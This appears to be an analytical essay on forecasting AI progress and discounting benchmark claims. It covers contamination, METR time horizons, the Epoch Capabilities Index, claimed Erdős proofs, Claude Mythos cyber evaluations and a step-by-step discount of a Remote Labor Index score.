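Suppose a question asks what the record on test Y will be at the end of next year, and the record is now 80%. A forecaster thinks the next leading model could solve 84% of such tasks, but expects leaked answers and a favourable harness to add four points to the announced score. She also sees a 25% chance that the company won't publish in time, which would leave the record at 80%. Her forecast should be 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 80, or 86%. If she removes the four points first, she will forecast 83%, which will be three points too low on average. If the question is what the model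 can do, she should answer 84%, whether or not the company publishes.

A question's resolution rules determine which distortions a forecast should include. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the best of five attempts on SWE-bench Verified but accepted the best of 128 on RE-Bench, where an automatic score can pick out the best attempt. On MATH, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% in August 2023, compared with the June record of 69.6%. One reader of Steinhardt's post, who had helped to collect the benchmark's human scores, said such results shouldn't count because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand options. Another replied that nothing in the text of the Metaculus question excluded them. Both scores are informative about ability, with and without code, but a forecaster had to guess which one would settle the question.

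Questions about what AI can do are harder to settle. Cotra predicted that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party, from the invitations to the cake. By August every component seemed to exist, but she knew of no public example, so she marked the prediction as unclear.

This limits what we can conclude from the track record. If contamination inflated scores by more each year, record scores would have exceeded even a perfect forecast of ability. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU could therefore have been too low partly because the scores were inflated. Contamination can't explain the Olympiad result, because the organisers set new problems every year and no model can have memorised the answers. The superforecasters who gave gold a 2.3% chance underestimated a real ability.

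### Mathematical claims that outsiders could check

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, which was useful but was not evidence that the model could produce new mathematics.

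Others soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Ten days later they had a solution to problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier solution to that problem, and a program called Aristotle confirmed the logic.

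A team led by Google DeepMind then tried 700 of the listed problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A forecaster who heard early in 2026 that AI had solved an "open" Erdős problem had good reason to wait for a literature search.

The evidence soon became much stronger. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and nine leading mathematicians vouched for the proof. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. In December the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months in "Quantifying the mathocalypse", more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025.

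A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once a proof passes, a forecaster has no reason to discount its correctness, whoever produced it. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind, and Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously. Passing the checker also doesn't show that a proof is new. A proof for problem 333 could have passed even though the problem had been solved 48 years earlier.

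A list of solved problems also omits the failures. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or nearly $12,000 at $300 an attempt.

When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances on 1 August, it did not say how many problems it had tried. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text it charges for. A commenter at Understanding AI says that OpenAI also tried problems it failed to solve, and guesses that it solved at most 1–5% of the problems it tried. Ten successes would then mean at least 200 to 1,000 attempts. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was at least $40,000 to $200,000.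 That is still cheap for ten research results, but it is 20 to 100 times OpenAI's estimate.

The count of 32 in 100 is less open to this objection because the problems were ranked by how often papers mention them, so AI companies couldn't fill the list with problems they had already solved. However, the count doesn't measure the cost of each solution, and frequently mentioned problems may not be typical.

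The amount of human help varied too. Price asked one chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy check it, and repeated this until the answer seemed to work. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 did better when the prompt made a problem sound easier than it was. Neither could have judged every result alone, so they recruited mathematicians to check the proofs. This help matters for a forecast about AI doing research without humans. Cotra had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish, and in August she called the result ambiguous. The mathematics seemed good enough, but several people doubted that AI could explain it well enough in writing.

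### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous for general release, so most outsiders couldn't test the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because it left the test conditions and the role of humans unclear.

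One of Anthropic's own results shows why people were sceptical. Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into fully working attacks in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test setup lacked some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those two, the success rate was 4.4%. So although the 72% was correct for the flaws tested, it was a very poor estimate of how often the model would succeed with others.

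Independent tests found a real improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier than a well-guarded real one. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of its computing budget, so the result may understate what it could do with more.

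Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators saw no difference between the two models because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

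The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this kind of work are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

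Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds at "50/50", but a forecaster can be more specific by judging exploitation and finding flaws separately. Someone who dismissed the announcement as hype and kept to the old trend would have been about seven months behind on exploitation. For finding flaws, nobody has published the decisive comparison, in which an older model searches the same code with the same budget. Without it, the comparison discount on that part of the claim could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 100%.

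## What the distortions do to trend lines

Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend depends on the accuracy of the trend line. Forecasters draw such lines through years of reported records and extend them to guess when AI will reach some threshold, so errors in the scores make the predicted dates wrong. How wrong the dates are depends mostly on whether the overstatement in the scores stayed constant or grew.

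### Level and slope

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete doubles in length every d months. On a logarithmic scale that growth is a straight line. If every measurement is too high by the same factor k, the measured line runs parallel to the true one, log₂(k) doublings above it. AI then reaches any given length later than the measured line predicts, by

delay = d × log₂(k)

If a quantity doubles every 5 months, a twofold overstatement means it will reach every threshold 5 months later than forecast. A tenfold overstatement would ruin most forecasts, but here it means a delay of only about 17 months because the quantity grows so fast.

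A growing overstatement changes the slope. With a measured doubling time of 5 months, task length appears to grow 5.3-fold a year. If the overstatement itself grows 1.3-fold a year, true growth is 5.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 4.1-fold, and the true doubling time is about 5.9 months. The resulting delay gets longer the further ahead the forecaster looks:

| Threshold (illustrative) | Measured line | Constant twofold overstatement | Today's figure correct, growth overstated 1.3-fold a year |
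|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's measured length | 17 months | 22 months | 20 months |
| 1,000 times today's measured length | 50 months | 55 months | 59 months |

A twofold error in the level matters more than a modest drift for a forecast one or two years out, but the drift matters more several years out if it continues.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend line of this kind comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits the curve

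chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task with t equal to h has a 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures difficulty, and AI agents usually finish tasks of that difficulty several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much performance varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

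METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with an interval of roughly six to eight. After revising its task set in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, a model would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 52 months if horizons doubled every seven months, 32 months if they doubled every 4.3, and 27 months if they doubled every 3.6. The choice of period therefore moves the date by up to about two years.

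METR (2026) calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The doubling time since 2023 is about 5.4 months on the old task set and 4.3 months on the new one. The human completion times are another weak point, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons and their doubling times, treating the human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

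One bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test would affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need. Recent models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so the horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Requiring higher reliability lowers the trend line but barely changes its slope. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, and METR reports very similar trends for both. The curve implies this if β is the same for every model, because the two horizons then differ by a constant factor. A forecaster who needs 80% reliability should add about ten months to a date read off the 50% line. Nobody has measured the trend at 99% reliability, which would require many more short tasks.

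In the original paper, models also succeeded less often on messier tasks, with vaguer goals or less feedback, but this did not clearly change the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a larger problem. It compares time horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

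A constant 33-fold gap equals about 22 months of growth at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A widening gap would call for a trend discount, but the evidence for it is a few months of data from one company. The horizons were also inferred from index scores instead of measured on METR's tasks, so some of the gap may be conversion error. This evidence is still the best available reason to doubt that the benchmark trend carries over unchanged to company research.

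The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so a trend line fitted from 2023 includes some doublings that required relatively little improvement. But this can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after that.

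The newest points are very noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). If the 5 hours is treated as exact, the doubling time between these two models could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years. The real uncertainty is smaller, because both models faced the same tasks and share some errors. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

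Noise in the highest measurements didn't justify keeping to the old trend line. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so she thought her forecast was much too low and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also doubts that hours will remain a meaningful unit. People can split a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour debugging job, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage far longer projects by dividing them up.

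### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks, so that no single test has to cover the whole range. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and then finds the values that best fit

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of a model's capability.

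The formula also shows why steady progress can look sudden on a single test. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, Epoch's figure for ARC-AGI, a model 22 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score 1%. If capability rises by 14 points a year, the next year's model should score 16% and the one after that 78%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would have expected the third to be 31%.

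According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its scores come from its own runs, from the benchmarks' creators and, for a set of older benchmarks, from developers. Epoch's published equations allow some benchmarks to be noisier than others, but they have no term for who ran the test, so Epoch doesn't automatically discount a developer's own score.

If a flaw raises every model's score on one benchmark, the fit will mostly lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. But if one developer inflates its scores on most benchmarks, its models' estimated capabilities will rise. Contamination that grows as a benchmark ages can make the whole frontier appear to improve faster, since the newest models gain most from it.

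A single inflated score doesn't change a trend line much. To add 5 points to a model's index score, an error would have to raise its result from 50% to about 74% on ARC-AGI, or from 50% to 60% on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope. It would also have to affect most of the model's other benchmarks. Epoch has estimated that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so even a 5-point error would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

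Near a benchmark's ceiling, a small difference in score changes the capability estimate more. *a benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to infer a model's capability from one FrontierMath score. A score of 50% gives 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4. If the index rises 14 points a year, the uncertainty grows from under three weeks of progress to more than three months in each direction.

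Changes in the index's slope are harder to interpret. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Epoch found that frontier progress sped up in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That could be a real acceleration, or points could have become easier to earn as developers trained for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. METR's horizons also began growing faster around the same time, but the two measures aren't fully independent, and the leading models were then crossing the stretch that Fithian found to be easy.

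A second dispute about acceleration is over whether the trend line got steeper or just jumped. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had recently improved at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well.

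METR's faster line rises by 29 points a year. If the old rate was half that, dprkay's slope would be about 24, and the two forecasts would differ by about 11 points after two years. In its assessment, METR argues against the idea that there was a jump with no change of slope, and dprkay doesn't dispute that. Scores from a few models released after the jump would help determine the slope more than any correction to the existing scores.

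### When composite indexes disagree

Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't guarantee that the index will show progress. Version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's composite index gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026), a report from the Korean news site inews24. Astra tied for fifth out of 202 models.

A forecaster using only that index would have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress between Sol and Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol on Epoch's index. That 4-point gap equals a little over three months of frontier growth. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An index weighted towards tests on which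 Astra was no better than Sol could easily show a tie.

The Artificial Analysis index had also changed its tests. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that the widely quoted scores of 66 for Fable 5.1 and 61 for Astra came from an outdated version, and that the current version had both at 53. A chart that joined the two versions would show both models' scores falling sharply, even though neither model had changed. Epoch refits its whole scale when it adds data, which avoids that break but can change old scores. By October, Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

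Two models can also tie on an index and differ considerably on real work. Epoch tested this with tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, of their successors, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

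The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap is probably real, but it could easily be 5 points or 30. It is more useful for choosing between the two models than for judging the trend, since two rounds a month apart can't show whether index points are becoming worth less in real work.

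### What could make the distortion grow or shrink

Discounting a trend is justified only if a distortion changes over time. Some of the likely distortions of this kind make progress look faster than it is, and others make it look slower.

| What changes | Effect on the measured slope |
|---|---|
| Developers spend more test-time compute | Too steep for ability at a fixed budget; correct for ability at any price |
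| Developers try more variants before reporting one | Slightly too steep |
| A public test ages and its answers spread | Too steep |
| Harnesses improve | Too steep for the model alone; correct for the model and harness together |
| Testers keep an old harness while developers build models for richer ones | Too flat |
| Scores approach the maximum, or strong models run into errors in the answer key | Too flat |

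Selection bias is probably the least important of these, because each extra variant adds less luck than the one before. On the invented test Y, going from 10 equally good variants to 50 would raise the winner's score by at most 1.3 points, which would add about 0.4 points a year to the trend if it happened over three years.

Test-time compute can matter much more. The two runs of the o3 preview suggested a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of compute. If budgets rose tenfold a year and the gain per doubling held, spending alone would add about 5 points a year. A forecaster should subtract those points when estimating what AI can do at today's prices, but keep them when estimating what a well-funded laboratory can do. The second estimate also depends on how long budgets can keep rising that fast.

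*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about training. Its author expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer scale up as quickly. The trend line would then bend even though the past gains were real and there was no distortion to remove.

Where researchers have checked, ageing tests have distorted trends less than many people expected. Gains on the old ImageNet images carried over in full to the rebuilt test, so the trend discount there was zero or slightly negative. The leading language models of 2024 scored as well, or nearly as well, on new school mathematics problems as on the old ones. SWE-bench Verified is more worrying, but nobody has measured how much faster its record score rose because models had memorised repairs.

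Changing the harness usually makes scores jump. If the jump falls near the end of a short series, it looks like acceleration, as when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter score with Sol's standard score. Benchmark ceilings make progress look slower, as they did with Astra's gain in the adapter, but they are easier to spot.

These effects can cancel each other out, so listing reasons why scores are inflated doesn't establish that a trend is too steep. They also can't all grow indefinitely. Contamination can't raise a score above 100%, and once every developer uses a good harness, there is little more to gain from switching. A forecaster who finds that overstatement grew 1.3-fold last year therefore has weak grounds for assuming it will keep growing at that rate for the next ten years.

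### How fast algorithms improve

Some forecasts rest on a different trend, the falling amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level. The standard estimate comes from Ho and co-authors, who in 2024 collected more than 200 published measurements of how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from a few standard collections. They fitted an equation relating a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training text and the year, and attributed the effect of the year to better algorithms. They estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months.

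This method inherits any bias in the published results. If researchers tuned new designs carefully and old ones badly, as the re-runs of the LSTM suggest, the extra tuning will be counted as algorithmic progress. But a one-time error has little effect on a rate estimated over 11 years. Gundlach and co-authors put the total gain implied by Ho and co-authors' work at about 22,000-fold, a halving about every nine months. If bad tuning had made the oldest models look four times less efficient than they were, the true gain would be 5,500-fold, and the halving time would lengthen only to about eleven months.

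Gundlach and co-authors tested the estimate directly in 2025. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and could account for a gain of less than tenfold. From other papers, they estimated that the inventions they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The total was under 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

They then trained models at several sizes and found that the benefit of switching from the LSTM to the Transformer grew with the amount of computation. Most of the other changes they tested helped by about the same factor at every scale. Extrapolating the Transformer's advantage to the largest models of 2023 brought the total gain to 6,930-fold.

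The correction therefore depends on model size. For frontier models, a gain of 6,930-fold over 11 years means a halving time of about ten months instead of nine, so forecasters need almost no trend discount. For small models, a gain of under 100-fold means a halving time of at least 20 months, so someone forecasting what a small laboratory can train should cut the published rate by more than half. The frontier figure is partly an extrapolation, because nobody trained an LSTM at the scale of a 2023 frontier model.

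The experiments are a stronger challenge to the smooth line. If one change of architecture accounts for most of the gain, progress came mostly in one large step, which became more valuable as companies scaled up their models. The average rate over those 11 years would then be a poor guide to the next two or three, which may or may not include another such step.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives newer evidence from actual training runs. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on the same hardware. By early 2026 they had cut the time about 25-fold in under two years, doubling the speed roughly every five months. This seems to contradict Gundlach and co-authors' finding for small models, but the contest measures elapsed time, so gains from using the chips more efficiently count too. Entrants have also fitted their methods to one target, and some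 of their gains may not carry over to other models.

### The argument against extrapolation

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends is the wrong way to forecast AI more than a few years ahead, however carefully forecasters correct them. Trends exist only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and Erdil expects most of its future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do. His main example is a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. These were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

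Erdil thinks economists repeat this mistake. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years by multiplying together the share of work exposed to language models, the share worth automating and the likely savings. Erdil considers that a reasonable estimate for a slightly better version of existing models, but not for whatever AI will exist after ten years.

As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for any task a person can do. Developers already have that much computing power, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding one will take between the computation already spent (up to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for evolution's search, with each tenfold step equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of those 15 steps, giving a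 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Recent results support part of his case. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and within months GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. No line drawn through the early scores would have predicted that, and correcting them for a few points of exaggeration would not have improved the forecast. An index can help when a model is improving on other tests while its score on a hard one stays near zero, but only if someone can estimate how hard that test is, which nobody can do when every model scores zero.

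But Erdil's alternative also extrapolates. It assumes that computation will grow a thousandfold by 2030, and its answer depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody can measure. Lowering that limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the answer from 20% to 30%. Errors of a few months in METR's or Epoch's trends look small compared with that uncertainty. Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

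His concession covers most of the questions where a forecaster would discount a benchmark score. A forecaster predicting the next year or two of progress on software tasks has a trend to work from, and correcting it can improve the forecast. When every system still fails a task, there is no slope to correct, and the forecaster needs other evidence about how hard the task is.

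## Discounting a new claim, step by step

When a new record appears and there is a trend to compare it with, a forecaster can work out the discount in seven steps:

1. Fix the question being forecast.
2. Find out which tasks, harness, number of attempts and budget produced the score, and who ran and graded the test.
3. Rebuild a like-for-like comparison, or set limits on what one would show.
4. Calculate the sampling error.
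5. Shrink the score toward what the earlier trend predicted.
6. Widen the interval for whatever the developer hasn't disclosed.
7. Write down what new evidence would reverse the adjustment.

Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), makes a good test case. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists its score on the Remote Labor Index as 41.3%. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%. When the index came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%.

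### What the index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance jobs. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

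Three people independently compare the AI's work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. An agent called Manus set the starting score of 2.5% by completing six projects. With so few successes, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 5%.

### The question and the test

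The right correction to the 41.3% depends on the forecast. Someone predicting next year's record on the index should not correct for any flaw that its leaderboard would allow. Someone predicting how much paid work AI could take over should weight projects by their value, because the index counts a $200 project and a $10,000 project equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value. The index also leaves out jobs that require talking to clients or working in a team. The example below estimates only the share of the index's projects that Fable 5.2 would complete under the usual human grading.

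Anthropic's table doesn't give the number of projects, the graders, the harness or the budget, and refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Readers can work out the number of projects from the scores. All four scores match a whole number of successes out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), which would happen by chance about one time in 300. Two of the scores don't match any whole number out of 230, the number of projects that the index's owners keep private.

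The graders were probably human. Outsiders can download only ten of the projects, so a test on all 240 needs the cooperation of the index's owners, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, who rely on human graders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, explains why. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

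| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores were 2.3 to 2.9 times too high. If a judge like this had produced Anthropic's table, human graders would have given Fable 5.2 only 14–18%. But the same correction would put Fable 5.1 at 6–8%, less than half the 15.8% that human graders gave its predecessor, Fable 5, in July. It is therefore unlikely that an AI judge inflated the scores in Anthropic's table.

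Human graders make mistakes too. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they graded was bad. Two graders who each passed 2.9% of projects at random would agree just as often, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliable graders are when 41% of the work passes. Graders spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, and some faults are easy to miss. In July, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the model was malformed.

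The harness has changed since the index began. The first agents had a spending limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the testers were running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent checked each piece of work against the brief, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The limit was now $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output cost more. Any customer could arrange the same check, so these revisions don't inflate the score the way using the answer key to pick the best of several attempts would.

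### Limits on a fair comparison

Without a re-run, a forecaster can still limit how much the harness contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the July harness. If no agent from October 2025 would have beaten it there, the starting point under July's conditions was at most 8.3%. The rise would then be at least 33 points instead of 38.8, a comparison discount of up to 15%. In ratios the difference is much larger, because 41.3% is 16.5 times 2.5% but only five times 8.3%. (This assumes that Anthropic's harness was no stronger than July's.)

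The 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is harder to check, because the two models may have had different budgets. Applying the comparison discount from GPT-6 Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 (24% to 40%) would shrink the lead to 12–15 points. A larger budget is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Fable 5.1 costs 25% more per token than Fable 5.2, so its budget was probably at least as high, and it still scored below Opus 5.5.

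When a test is missing projects, a forecaster can make a simpler calculation by counting them as failures. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects. The first published score was 16.1%, or 35 projects out of 218. If the model had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 projects out of 240.

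In some rows of Anthropic's table, the scores can't be compared. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and an OpenAI model scored 61%, but according to a footnote, the companies' scores come from different tasks.

### Chance and the earlier trend

With 240 projects, the standard error is 3.2 points for Fable 5.2's score and 2.6 for Opus 5.5's. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the standard error of the lead would be 4.1 points, and a 20-point lead would be almost five standard errors. But both models attempted the same projects, so the standard error of the lead is probably smaller. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating it from the differences between the models' scores on individual questions. If Fable 5.2 completed every project that Opus 5.5 did and 48 more, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the lead would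 be nearly eight standard errors.

Miller also recommends a larger standard error when questions come in related groups. Some freelancers supplied more than one project to the original pool. If the final projects came in pairs from the same freelancer, and the results within each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error on 41.3% would rise from 3.2 to 3.6 points.

The choice of effort setting could also have raised Fable 5.2's score by luck. The table lists Fable 5.2 at "high" effort and the other models at their highest available setting. If Anthropic tried four equally good settings and reported the best, doing so would add at most about 3 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the lead, and the remaining doubts are about the setup and the grading.

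The next two steps use the earlier shrinkage formula with one new term:

best estimate = prior + (t² ÷ (t² + s² + u²)) × (score − prior)

As before, t is the uncertainty around the prior and s is the sampling error. The new term, u, is the uncertainty from undisclosed details. A large u widens the final interval and pulls the estimate toward the prior.

The prior should come from results that don't share the new claim's possible flaws, which here means July's human-graded scores and earlier ones. When scores are near zero, odds (successes divided by failures) track a trend better than percentage points. The odds of the best agent completing a project rose about 7.3-fold in the eight months to Fable 5. At that pace, the score would have reached 39% five months later, when Fable 5.2 appeared. But if the score at the start of those eight months was really 8.3%, growth was much slower and the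 same calculation gives 23%. A reasonable prior is the midpoint, 31%, give or take 10 points.

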